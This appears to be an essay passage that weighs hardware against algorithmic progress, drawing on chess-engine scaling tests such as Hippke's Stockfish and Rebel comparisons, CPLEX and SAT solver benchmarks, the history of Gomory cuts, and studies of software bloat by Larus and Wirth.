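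Later programs also use shortcuts that, unlike alpha-beta, sometimes miss a good move. In null-move pruning, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position would still be so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program drops the whole branch. With late move reductions, the program searches less deeply after moves it ranks low. The time these shortcuts save usually makes up for the moves they miss.

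Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, measure playing strength. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91 percent. Only differences have a meaning, and they are most reliable between players who have faced the same opponents.

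### What a faster machine was worth

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson played copies of his chess machine, Belle, against each other. A copy that searched three half-moves deep scored 4 points out of 20 against a copy that searched four. Programmers at the time estimated that doubling a machine's speed added about 100 Elo points, although Thompson found that the benefit shrank above a rating of about 2000.

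IBM's Deep Blue took this approach furthest. According to a timeline in Coding Horror's *Chess*, the project's machines went from 50,000 positions per second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, a 4,000-fold increase. The 1997 machine had 480 chips designed only for chess, and it beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

Better software could have done the same job with far less hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on LessWrong, Hippke (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played on older computers. He simulated slower hardware by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine, and used published benchmarks to convert those limits into processor speeds. He then had Stockfish play 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs.

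Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 486 processor from 1994 ran at about 70 MIPS, so if anyone had known how to write the program, a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put the rating of Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 on modern hardware and 3,000 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer from the time of the Deep Blue match. In his benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examined about 6,200 positions per second on a Pentium 75, which was somewhat faster than the 486. Deep Blue examined over 30,000 times as many. Examining a position takes a different amount of work on special chips than on a general processor, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

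These ratings may be too low for Stockfish on the 486. Games between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences between them, so Hippke may have subtracted too many points for each slowdown. He used older programs as a check, which should have limited the error.

### Old programs on new machines

Hippke had tested new software on old hardware but not old software on new hardware. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of both tests. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed two measurements:

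- How little compute does the new program need to match the old program on the old machine?
- How much compute does the old program need to match the new program on the new machine?

The compute saved on the old machine shows how much programmers have improved at the task they faced at the time. The compute the old program needs on the new machine also reflects any adaptation to faster hardware.

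In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) reported the missing test. He wanted to use Fritz, but the 1990s version could not communicate with modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6, a later version of the program that won the 1992 world computer championship. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in a first run, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much.

He then rented a server and played 1,911 games between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none. This put it 941 points behind Stockfish, with a margin of error of 63, and gave it a rating of about 2689. Its rating on a Pentium 90 from 1994 had been 2415. About 200 times as much compute therefore added only 274 points, or 36 per doubling. Programmers once expected 100 per doubling.

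The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points. Hippke credited 23 percent of it to compute and 77 percent to algorithms, but this split depends on upgrading the hardware first. Stockfish 8 reached 2850 on a 486, which is 435 points more than Rebel on a slightly faster machine. If the software were upgraded first, it would therefore account for at least 36 percent of the gap, and hardware for up to 64 percent. The comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of Stockfish and several rating lists, but it shows how much the order matters. Earlier, AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) had cited Grace's estimate that hardware accounted for about half of chess progress.

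Over shorter periods the order matters less. Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one, while a good home processor had become about 8 times faster. When he slowed the new version down instead, the factor was about 30. The new version therefore provided nearly all of the eight-year gain at either amount of compute. However, the slowed-down test had only ten games, and all the games were fast.

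### Fifty-fold or a thousand-fold

Christiano used Hippke's results to ask what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer championship, which Fritz won. With the algorithms of Stockfish 8, a team could have won using about a fiftieth of the compute. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for well under a thousandth of the money. By this measure hardware contributed more, with an improvement of more than three orders of magnitude compared with about 1.7 for software.

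The order reverses if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015. Modern software on older hardware comes fairly close to that level, but the old software remains far below it. Rebel would need 26 more doublings, or 67 million times as much compute, to close its remaining gap of 941 points at 36 points per doubling. The margin of error makes this number very uncertain, but even the favourable end implies a factor of about a million. The true factor is probably larger, because each doubling adds fewer points than the one before.

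| Strength to be matched | Old program | New program | Compute saved by new program |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Computer champion of 1995 | Fritz | Stockfish 8 | about 50-fold |
| Rebel 6 on a 2021 computer | Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 | about 800-fold |
| Stockfish 13 on a 2021 server | Rebel 6 | Stockfish 13 | a million-fold or more |

The table uses two pairs of programs, so the rows are not exact points on one curve, but the trend is clear. The 800-fold figure comes from Hippke's direct comparison, in which Rebel needed 16 million positions per move to play as well as Stockfish did with 20,000.

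Christiano's two statements are both true because they are about savings at different levels of play. Twenty years of ideas would have let a competitor in 1995 play at the level of the time with 50 times less computing power. The saving is much larger for someone who wants to play at a modern level. Only the 50-fold saving is relevant to a team that must work with the hardware it has. Christiano expected a much higher figure for a comparison with Deep Blue, whose designers had spent far more on hardware.

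Chess strength flattens out because each extra half-move of search multiplies the work, so depth grows only with the logarithm of compute, and each added half-move then brings less than the last. One reader of Hippke's results summarized the pattern as

rating = *a* × log(log(compute)) + *b* × time

where *a* and *b* are constants. If compute grows exponentially, the hardware term adds *a*/*t* points in year *t*, while software adds a steady *b*. Hardware dominates at first and software later. The formula is only a fit by eye, but it explains how Moravec could see chess as a triumph of hardware in 1998 while later programmers saw mostly software gains.

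### Memory

New software could still depend on new hardware if it ran badly on old machines. In the discussion of Christiano's comparison, one participant claimed that new chess programs do. Another replied that modern Stockfish beats historical programs given equal resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. If that is right, a programmer in 1994 could have used much of the gain immediately, without waiting for faster processors.

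Memory limits this conclusion. In his first experiment, Hippke gave Stockfish one gigabyte, which he conceded was "almost unheard of" on a 486. Stockfish uses most of its memory to store positions it has already examined. Hippke reported that changing the size of this store usually altered the rating by only a few points, but we can't infer from this how Stockfish would perform with a few megabytes. He also found that Stockfish 8's advantage shrank on machines from the 386 era, which had too little compute for any algorithm to do much.

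Chess programmers argued over the same point in 2025. Zhukov (2025) posted a match in *The future of computer chess* between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Fruit lost heavily even though it had 1,000 times as much thinking time. The chess programmer Christopher Whittington replied that most of the new algorithms came from "hardware allowing it". He argued that Stockfish needs memory for its tables and speed to build up knowledge about a position in the first milliseconds of a search.

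Another participant, Thorsten Czub, proposed a stricter test. The Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer of the early 1990s, had a 5 MHz processor, 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory, and it reached a rating of 1950. If the progress was really in algorithms, Czub said, modern programmers should be able to beat it on the same machine. One respondent guessed that they could add at least 200 points, but that nobody would do the work unpaid.

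Zhukov also pointed to ice4, which has a rating of 3151 and shows that a strong chess program can fit into 4,096 bytes. That rating comes from a modern computer, though, with much more working memory than the Mephisto. Run-time hardware therefore explains some of the gain, particularly on the smallest machines, but the 486 and Fruit results are hard to reconcile with Whittington's view that it explains most of the gain.

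### Ten billion test games

His argument is stronger for development compute. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes through a public system called Fishtest. Volunteers run a program that downloads the old and new versions, plays them against each other in the background and reports the results.

The system keeps comparing how well two hypotheses explain the results, for example that the change is useless and that it adds a few Elo points. It stops when one explains them about 19 times as well as the other. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system needs even fewer games because it scores them in pairs instead of one at a time. The system also uses an algorithm to tune the program's numerical settings.

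The forum thread *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site* reports a successful test in which the new version won 8,174 games, lost 7,956 and drew 23,688, a lead of about two Elo points. At half a minute per game, those 39,818 games would take one modern processor core about two weeks. A Pentium 75 would need roughly nine years to examine the same number of positions.

A developer in 1995 could have used shorter games, but that would not have closed the gap. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the improvement, so detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100 times as many games as detecting a 20-point gain. Cheap computing lets developers find small improvements that earlier programmers could not have distinguished from luck. Stockfish gained 120 points in its first year with Fishtest. By 2026 Fishtest had played over 10.3 billion games and used more than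 20,900 years of processor time, the equivalent of about 1,600 processors running continuously since 2013.

Many of the resulting changes would run on an old computer, so a cross test would not measure how much this development compute contributed. Some developers might have guessed the same changes without the tests, but they would also have accepted many harmful ones.

### A small network from a large amount of training

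Stockfish used to evaluate positions with rules that people had written and tuned. In 2020 its developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network learns to score positions from examples. Its first layer adds up stored numbers for the pieces and their squares. Most moves change only one or two pieces, so the program can subtract the old numbers and add the new ones instead of recalculating the whole sum. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to use inside an alpha-beta search.

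Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, gained 168 points over version 11 in fast games and 90 in the slowest ones, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026). Version 11 had gained 29 and 47 points over its own predecessor. Home computers did not improve comparably in the eight months between versions 11 and 12.

The network takes little compute to run but a lot to produce. The Stockfish developers trained version 18 on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a program with a much larger neural network that had learned chess by playing against itself. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions of positions, again scored by a Leela network. Part of Stockfish's strength therefore comes from the compute already used to train Leela.

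Christiano wanted to leave out such learned knowledge if producing it took more compute than the old program's developers could have afforded. A reader of his post objected that this would remove the main source of recent progress, and gave the example of KataGo, a program that plays Go. KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it barely searches, while older Go programs could not reach that level on large clusters. The reader said that the underlying algorithms were comparatively old and that the training had become practical only with new hardware.

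Large neural networks suit old machines less well than handwritten evaluation does. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a Pentium 200, but that Stockfish 8, which uses handwritten evaluation, needed about half as much compute to reach the same rating. NNUE avoids some of this disadvantage because it is small, but a network that fits easily into a modern computer's memory may still be too big for a 486.

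### Current programs

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 rating points over version 18. Stockfish has won every main season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading computer tournament, since late 2020. Its rating on a widely used computer list is about 3650, which is 800 points above Kasparov's in 1997, though humans and computers are rated on separate lists and have rarely played each other.

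Hardware is still improving as well. On the best machines, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second, more than Deep Blue did with its special chips. Stockfish's developers say it beats any human even on old or low-end hardware.

Chess programs have also continued to improve on the same hardware. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci matched Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6, a finalist in the 2018 championship. Both programs ran on the same processor, but Stockfish had a hundredth of the thinking time and a sixteenth of the memory for stored positions. Stockfish won 65.5 to 34.5. One informal match of 100 games cannot measure the compute-equivalent gain precisely, but the result suggests it was more than 100-fold in about eight years.

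The Stockfish developers estimate that version 17, released in 2024, can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 from 2021 with about the same quality. This implies that analysis speed on the same computer doubled roughly every 15 months, faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The estimate does not include the compute that volunteers and developers used to test the changes and train the networks.

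## Solvers for optimisation and logic problems

The best evidence against the claim comes from solvers, general-purpose programs that find the cheapest plan within a set of restrictions, or an answer that satisfies a set of logical conditions. Airlines, power companies and manufacturers use them to plan their operations. Solvers are easier to compare than renderers because two solvers that finish the same problem should reach the same best result and differ only in how long they take.

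### Three kinds of problem

In linear programming, the solver chooses quantities that make a total as small or as large as possible. The total and the restrictions are all simple weighted sums. Borndörer and Grötschel (2012), in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, introduced the subject to their students with a diet problem. In a slightly altered version, the task is to

minimise *b* + *p*

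subject to 2*b* + *p* ≥ 4 and *b* + 2*p* ≥ 4

where *b* and *p* are portions of beans and potatoes at $1 each. The first restriction guarantees enough protein and the second enough carbohydrate. The cheapest diet is 1⅓ portions of each, for $2.67.

The allowed diets form a region with straight edges, and one of its corners is always a cheapest diet. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a cheaper neighbouring corner until no neighbour is cheaper. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the region. They became practical after Narendra Karmarkar published a paper on them in 1984.

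In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers. If the shop sells only whole portions, the cheapest diet costs $3, for example one portion of beans and two of potatoes. Rounding 1⅓ down to 1 breaks both restrictions. The standard method, branch and bound, first solves the problem without the whole-number rule. It then picks a fractional quantity and splits the problem in two, here with *b* ≤ 1 in one branch and *b* ≥ 2 in the other. It repeats this in each branch, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number answer so far. A hard problem can need millions of branches.

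A cutting plane is an extra restriction that removes fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Adding the two diet restrictions gives 3*b* + 3*p* ≥ 8, so *b* + *p* is at least 2⅔. If both quantities are whole, their sum must be at least 3. With *b* + *p* ≥ 3 as a third restriction, the cheapest corners are whole numbers, and the solver doesn't need to branch. Solvers also use presolve, which simplifies a problem before the search starts, for instance by removing quantities that can have only one value.

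In a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, every variable is either true or false, and the solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. Two conditions might be:

not *A*, or not *C*, or *D*

not *A*, or not *C*, or not *D*

If *A* and *C* are both true, *D* would have to be true and false at once. A solver of the 1960s type, called DPLL after its four inventors, would back up and change its latest choice. It could then reach the same contradiction again for each combination of values of the unrelated variables, about a million times if there were 20 of them. A solver with clause learning identifies *A* and *C* as the cause, adds the condition "not *A*, or not *C*", and never sets both to true again.

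### The 43-million figure

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published the best-known figure on solver progress. The council quoted the mathematician Martin Grötschel on a production planning model, a linear program that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. The council attributed this 43-million-fold speedup to a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors multiplied by about 43,000 from better algorithms.

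The test behind it was almost certainly run by Robert Bixby, who founded the company that developed CPLEX, a leading commercial solver. Grötschel told his students in 2012 that much of his lecture came from Bixby, and a matching benchmark appears in Bixby's 2017 slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. The benchmark had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on the same type of computer, a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

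| Version | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The 43,000-fold gain was measured, but the 82 years was probably calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, which gives 81.6 years. This assumes an interaction of 1 and that a 1988 computer could have held the problem. Storing one eight-byte number for each variable takes about 12.7 megabytes. Bixby (2012) recalled in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that the personal computers in a 1986 solver comparison had 640 kilobytes. The largest problems in that comparison had about 1,000 constraints and 1,000 variables. A PC user in 1988 could not have used the 43,000-fold gain, because it was measured on a problem far too large for the machine.

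A single problem can also mislead because speed-ups vary so much. Anyone looking back over hundreds of problems can find one with an enormous gain, which may be far from typical. ZIB (2009), the Berlin institute where Grötschel worked, presented a very different example from a planning model for a beef business with about 241,000 restrictions. CPLEX 1.0 took 4.4 seconds and CPLEX 9.0 took 0.7, a gain of only sixfold in sixteen years. This task was easier, since the solver started from an earlier solution and had to handle only a few changes.

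Hardware mattered more in this case. The business needed answers within 10 seconds, and a 1997 PC was about 20 times slower than a 2004 one. On a 1997 PC, the 1997 software would have taken 24 seconds, and even the 2004 software would have taken about 14. The 1988 software was fast enough on the 2004 machine.

The figure lost its qualifications as it spread. The Atlantic Council's *a world run on algorithms* (2013) presented a 43,000-fold improvement on one planning model as an improvement in "algorithm performance" generally.

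### Tests on hundreds of problems

In broader tests on linear programs, Bixby found an average speed-up between 1988 and 2004 of 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines. The software gain was about twice the hardware gain, compared with 43 times for the planning model. For each problem he used the fastest of three algorithms (two versions of the simplex method and one barrier method), so some of the software gain came from having more methods to choose from.

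Solvers for mixed-integer programs improved even more. In 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems. He used identical computers and gave each run up to 30,000 seconds. He multiplied the average speed-ups between successive versions and got a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times.

A direct comparison of the first and last versions gives a much smaller number. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mathematician Andrea Lodi made that comparison on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 67.9. His figure is probably too low because it counts an unfinished run as 30,000 seconds, when the run might have needed years. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the time limit, compared with 67 percent for the 2007 version.

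Bixby's figure has the opposite weakness. At each step he left out the problems that neither version could solve, so the set of problems changed from step to step. The 29,000 is the product of the speed-ups at each step, not the speed-up on any fixed set of problems.

By 2017 Bixby had added the gains of Gurobi, a newer solver from another company he co-founded, bringing the total speedup since 1991 to a factor of 1.3 million. He concluded that a current solver on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than a 1991 solver on a current computer. This comparison has the same weakness, and it also assumes that the current solver would fit into the old computer's memory.

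The 50-fold figure in the first section comes from Koch and colleagues, who compared commercial solvers from 2000 to 2003 with solvers from 2017 to 2020. For each problem they took the fastest old solver and the fastest new one, because different solvers do well on different problems. They ran both groups on a modern computer and estimated the hardware gain separately by running old software on both a Pentium III and the modern machine.

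| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 1,000 |

These averages cover only problems that both groups could solve within 24 hours, and the gains varied widely between problems. The total gain from old software on the Pentium III to new software on the modern computer was 33-fold on one mixed-integer problem and nearly 44,000-fold on another. In the second case, the old solver examined 28,354 branches over more than 32 hours, while the new one solved the problem in under three seconds without branching.

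More importantly, the averages leave out 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection, because the old solvers could not solve them within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took under two minutes. Counting each failure as if it had finished at the time limit gives a larger speed-up, but the figure depends on the limit chosen. It is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours.

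Faster hardware alone would not have helped much with these problems. The old solvers needed between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. Most of the others either took less than two hours already or could not be solved in 24. This is strong evidence that hardware alone was not sufficient, but it does not prove that the new methods could have appeared without faster hardware.

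The split between hardware and algorithmic gains is also less clear than the table suggests. Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain with programs that used mainly one processor core, but the new solvers could use eight cores, more memory and newer processor instructions. Any speedup from these counts as an algorithmic gain. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of the same test problems.

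Larger problems often gained more. In an earlier study of linear programs, the average speed-up from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3-fold, but it was over 20-fold for models with more than 500,000 constraints. This fits the idea that gains depend on scale, since larger computers let people build such models. A similar result for mixed-integer programs is harder to interpret. The average speed-up from 1997 to 2002 was 12-fold, but it was 528-fold for problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Choosing problems because the old solver was slow on them favours the new solver, even if size makes no difference.

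None of these tests measures how much compute went into developing the solvers. Bixby's comparison of twelve versions would have taken almost 22 years of computer time if every run had reached the time limit. Nobody could have tested on that scale with the machines of 1991. Such large tests matter mainly for finding small improvements, as with Stockfish.

### Old and new SAT solvers

The full results of the SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues show how much hardware and software depended on each other. These are the average numbers of problems solved, out of 200.

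| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone solved 27 more problems, and new software alone solved 41 more. Together they solved 138 more, so about half of the improvement required both.

The time limit causes part of this. Suppose a solver must run 100 times faster to finish a problem within 900 seconds, and new hardware and new software each give a tenfold speed-up. Neither is enough alone, but together they solve the problem, even though the speed-ups simply multiply and the interaction in running time is exactly 1. Counting solved problems therefore makes hardware and software look more dependent on each other than they are. But the newest solvers had already solved almost all the problems, which may have hidden some of their advantage.

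Some direct evidence also suggests that new solvers suit new machines. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver. On the old computer it solved only 77, while the other two new solvers solved 98 and 106. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for this, but suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and tuning for modern hardware contributed. Among the old solvers, siege went from 37 problems on the old computer to 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76.

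All three old solvers already used clause learning, which became the dominant method around 2001, so the experiment leaves out most of the benefit of that change. Satz, a 1998 solver without clause learning, solved only 9 problems on the 2019 computer. Each of the new solvers solved at least eight times as many on the 1999 computer.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of both types in the same style, without hardware-specific tricks, which makes the comparison fairer. His clause-learning solver solved 31 problems on the old computer, while his basic DPLL solver solved 4 on the new one. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the conditions first, the DPLL solver solved 45 on the new computer. So clause learning helped more than twenty years of hardware progress did when the DPLL solver ran alone, but not when it used the preprocessor.

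### Why cutting planes took forty years

Ralph Gomory invented a general way to produce cutting planes in 1957, but commercial solvers did not use them on a large scale until the late 1990s. The delay at first suggests that cutting planes, like other old ideas, had to wait for better hardware. *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) cites a test of the 2002 version of CPLEX on 106 problems, in which the developers switched off one feature at a time. Cutting planes made the solver 54 times faster, presolve made it 11 times faster, and better choices of which quantity to branch on made it 3 times faster.

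Hardware limited early solvers. Gomory first programmed his method on a machine with memory for about 100 characters and a board that held 120 instructions. He had to swap boards between the two halves of each step, and could solve problems with four or five variables. He later used larger IBM computers, where some problems finished quickly and others kept running. Hardware also limited early branch and bound. According to Bixby, the IBM 7094 version in the 1960s stored its data on tape, which forced the program to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. The machines of the 1970s removed this restriction and let programmers try methods that had been unworkable.

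However, hardware can't easily explain the rest of the delay. In 1983 and 1987, researchers added cutting planes and presolve to existing commercial solvers and, on the computers of the time, solved real problems that had looked intractable. The companies that sold solvers didn't adopt these techniques until more than ten years later. Bixby wrote that in the meantime, commercial solvers became faster only because of faster machines and better linear programming.

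The belief that Gomory's own cuts did not work probably held them back more than anything else. In 1963 he described the mixed-integer version as "almost completely computationally untested", and this was still true thirty years later. Textbooks nevertheless reported that the cuts failed in practice. One influential paper ruled out combining such cuts with a search tree, because a cut from one branch might be wrong in another.

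In 1993 Gérard Cornuéjols persuaded a doctoral student, Sebastian Ceria, to try Gomory cuts anyway. With the cuts, their program solved 86 percent of a standard set of test problems, compared with 55 percent for branch and bound alone. They and two colleagues published the results in *Gomory cuts revisited* (1996), which also described a simple way to make a cut from one branch valid in all the others. One referee complained that the paper contained nothing new, and another distrusted the results so much that he asked for the code.

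Engineering also accounts for some of the delay. Cornuéjols gave three reasons for the success. The program added many cuts at once where Gomory had added one, it combined them with branching, and by the 1990s the underlying linear programming software had become more stable. Stability matters because small rounding errors can produce a false cut that removes the best answer. Earlier commercial solvers were also closed systems that researchers could not easily build into their own programs, but CPLEX's designers let other programs call it as a component.

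In 1998 the CPLEX team tried to include as many neglected ideas from the previous thirty years as possible. The resulting release solved mixed-integer programs more than ten times faster than the one before, the largest jump in Bixby's test. He ran both releases on the same machine, and computers had not become ten times faster between them. The dual simplex method has a similar history. Carlton Lemke published it in 1954, but until the 1990s solvers used it mainly for a narrow task inside branch and bound. Better rules for choosing each step then often made it faster than the original simplex method.

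The delay therefore supports the premise that core ideas are old, but not the conclusion that inadequate hardware held them back. Cheap computing did make it easier for a doctoral student to test an unpopular idea on a whole collection of problems. It is hard to know how well the 1993 program would have run on a 1975 computer, which had less memory. By 1983, though, the main obstacles seem to have been that few people tried the cuts and that the surrounding software was poor.

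### Memory, parallel processors and graphics chips

Hardware has played a larger role in solving very large linear programs. Koch and colleagues attributed the main progress since 2001 to 64-bit computing, which lets a program use more than four gigabytes of memory. One problem from 2008 had 29 million variables and needed about 256 gigabytes, more than most researchers could get at the time. In 2009 a computer took 139 days to solve it. Ten years later, newer software on an 88-core machine took 16.5 hours. Bixby saw essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming algorithms between 2004 and 2012, while machines kept growing.

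Parallel hardware suits mixed-integer programming less well. Extra cores mainly let a solver examine more branches at once, but most of the new methods reduce the number of branches. In tests by Koch and colleagues, the old solvers finished 2 of 339 problems without branching, and the new ones finished 25. Better software therefore gains less from extra cores on such problems, which pushes the interaction below 1.

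Graphics chips may change this. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used them, because these chips work best on tables with few zeros. The tables in optimisation problems are mostly zeros, since each constraint usually involves only a few variables, and solvers save time by skipping the zeros. The 2026 survey *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists graphics chips, parallel computing and AI methods among recent advances. It also reports that several Chinese solvers launched since 2019 already rank among the best in public benchmarks.

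If graphics chips make solvers much faster, the gain will probably require algorithms designed for thousands of simultaneous calculations. Those algorithms would be hardware-enabled in a way that cutting planes were not, because they would have little advantage on a single-core computer.

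## Everyday software and inventions that came late

Renderers, chess programs and solvers each do one job that testers can time or score, but most software can't be measured this way. Nobody can say how many times better a 2008 word processor was than a 1985 one, because the later one did more things for people who expected more. For everyday software, it makes more sense to ask what programs can do that they couldn't before, how people build them, and what happened to the extra computing power.

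### Where the computing power went

In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, Larus (2008), who worked at Microsoft, tried to trace how software had used up the growth in processor speed. Over about a decade, the best scores on a standard processor test had risen 52-fold, but everyday programs did not seem 52 times faster. He described a cycle in which faster processors let companies add features, which require larger teams. Larger teams need higher-level languages and ready-made components to keep the work manageable. Those languages and components make programs slower, so customers want faster processors.

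Larus compared the size of Windows with the hardware Microsoft recommended for running it. The number of lines of code quadrupled between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, but then grew much more slowly than processor speed. The recommended processor speed and memory kept pace with Moore's law, and recommended disk space grew even faster. The growth in code therefore can't explain most of the increase in recommended hardware.

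The later magazine version of *Spending Moore's Dividend* gives a more detailed example, the Windows print spooler, which prepares documents and sends them to a printer. Its design had changed little since Windows 95, so one might expect it to run about 50 times faster on computers that were 50 times faster. In 2008 Oliver Foehr, a Microsoft developer, estimated what had used up the speed:

- New functions, mainly better security and notifications, slowed the spooler by a factor of 1.5 to 4.
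- Printer drivers added colour management and better handling of text and graphics, which cost another factor of 2.
- The image of a page grew from 1 megabyte to 96, because printers went from 300 dots per inch in black and white to at least 600 in full colour.
- Memory had not kept up with processors, and the spooler used memory in an inefficient pattern.

The first two items multiply to a slowdown of 3 to 8 times. The page image alone grew by nearly twice as much as processor speed. We can't multiply all the factors together, because not all of the spooler's work depends on the size of the image, but the largest factor makes the page look better. Film studios also used faster computers to make more detailed pictures.

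Larus also tested programs that only display the words "Hello World". A version in C#, a language that manages memory automatically, used about five times as much memory as one in the older language C. Showing the words in a pop-up window instead of as plain text took 21 times as much computation in C++ and 31 times as much in C#. In this small test, adding that visible feature had a far larger effect than switching from C++ to the more modern C#, which increased computation by a factor of 1.5 for plain text and 2.2 for the window.

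Layers of general-purpose components can be more wasteful. Larus cites a sample business program from IBM in which converting a date from one format to another took 268 subroutine calls and created 70 objects in memory. Each component did more than this program needed because it was written for many different programs.

Programmers also stopped looking for small savings. In the 1970s Bill Gates shortened a prompt from "READY" to "OK" to save a few bytes, a saving nobody would notice on a modern computer. According to Larus, programmers usually stop tuning a program once it runs acceptably on an ordinary machine, even if further work could halve the resources it needs. Programmers on large teams also find it hard to see how their part affects the speed of the whole program.

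Larus called these explanations hypotheses because nobody had systematically measured how software's resource use changed over time. His examples show that each cause is real, but not how much of the total it accounts for.

### Wirth's law

The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth (1995) was more critical. He recalled that a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory around 1970. Editors in 1995 needed about 100 times as much, though they still inserted, deleted and moved text. He quoted a rule he credited to someone named Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." The rule became known as Wirth's law.

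Taken literally, the law means that a given task takes longer every year on the newest computer. Lanier's overnight file indexing is not an example of this, because the job itself had grown, and Wirth did not time old and new programs on the same task. Larus's figures for Windows suggest a milder law, in which software's demands grow about as fast as hardware improves.

Wirth blamed companies for adding almost any feature that customers asked for, and deadlines for leaving no time to simplify. Every customer paid for all the features and used only a few. Larus mentions a Microsoft study of Office that reputedly found the same thing, with one person using perhaps a tenth of the features. But together, customers used all of them, so a feature that looks like bloat to one person may be another person's reason for buying the program.

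Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built a complete system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989 to prove that software could be smaller. It managed files, windows and a network, and its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. They wrote it in about five person-years. Oberon is good evidence that much of the software of the time was larger than its basic functions required. But Wirth and Gutknecht left out whatever they considered inessential, and many customers would not have accepted a basic system that let them work only with text, without pictures or icons.

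Oberon is poor evidence against higher-level languages. Wirth said that a strict language, which catches many mistakes before a program runs, was the main reason two people could finish such a complex system so quickly. He objected to badly designed layers but thought good ones made software smaller.

### How fast programming improves

Computers had become so much faster by the 1980s that many managers hoped the cost of writing software would fall as sharply. Brooks (1986) predicted in *No Silver Bullet* that no single technology or management technique would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided programming into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are deciding what a program must do and how its parts fit together. The accidental tasks are expressing that design in a programming language and making it fit the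 machine's memory and speed.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks argued that earlier progress had already removed much of the accidental work, so future progress would have to come from the essential part. If accidental work takes half of a project's time, removing all of it only doubles productivity. Accidental work would have to take nine tenths of the time for its removal to produce a tenfold gain.

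This argument implies a limit to how much hardware can help programmers. Squeezing a program into 64 kilobytes is accidental work, and cheap memory made it unnecessary. But once programmers no longer have to think about memory, they gain little from more of it. If Brooks was right, hardware enabled large gains in programming early on and smaller ones later.

*Yannis's Law* (2003), a short web page, gives a more optimistic estimate, that programmer productivity doubles every six years. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas wrote that a good programmer could build a certain indexing program in a week or two. By 2003, according to the page, a good programmer should need only an hour or two, a 40-fold improvement in 31 years. The page attributes the gain to reusable components, better tools and languages, better education, and fast machines that let programmers choose convenient solutions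 over efficient ones.

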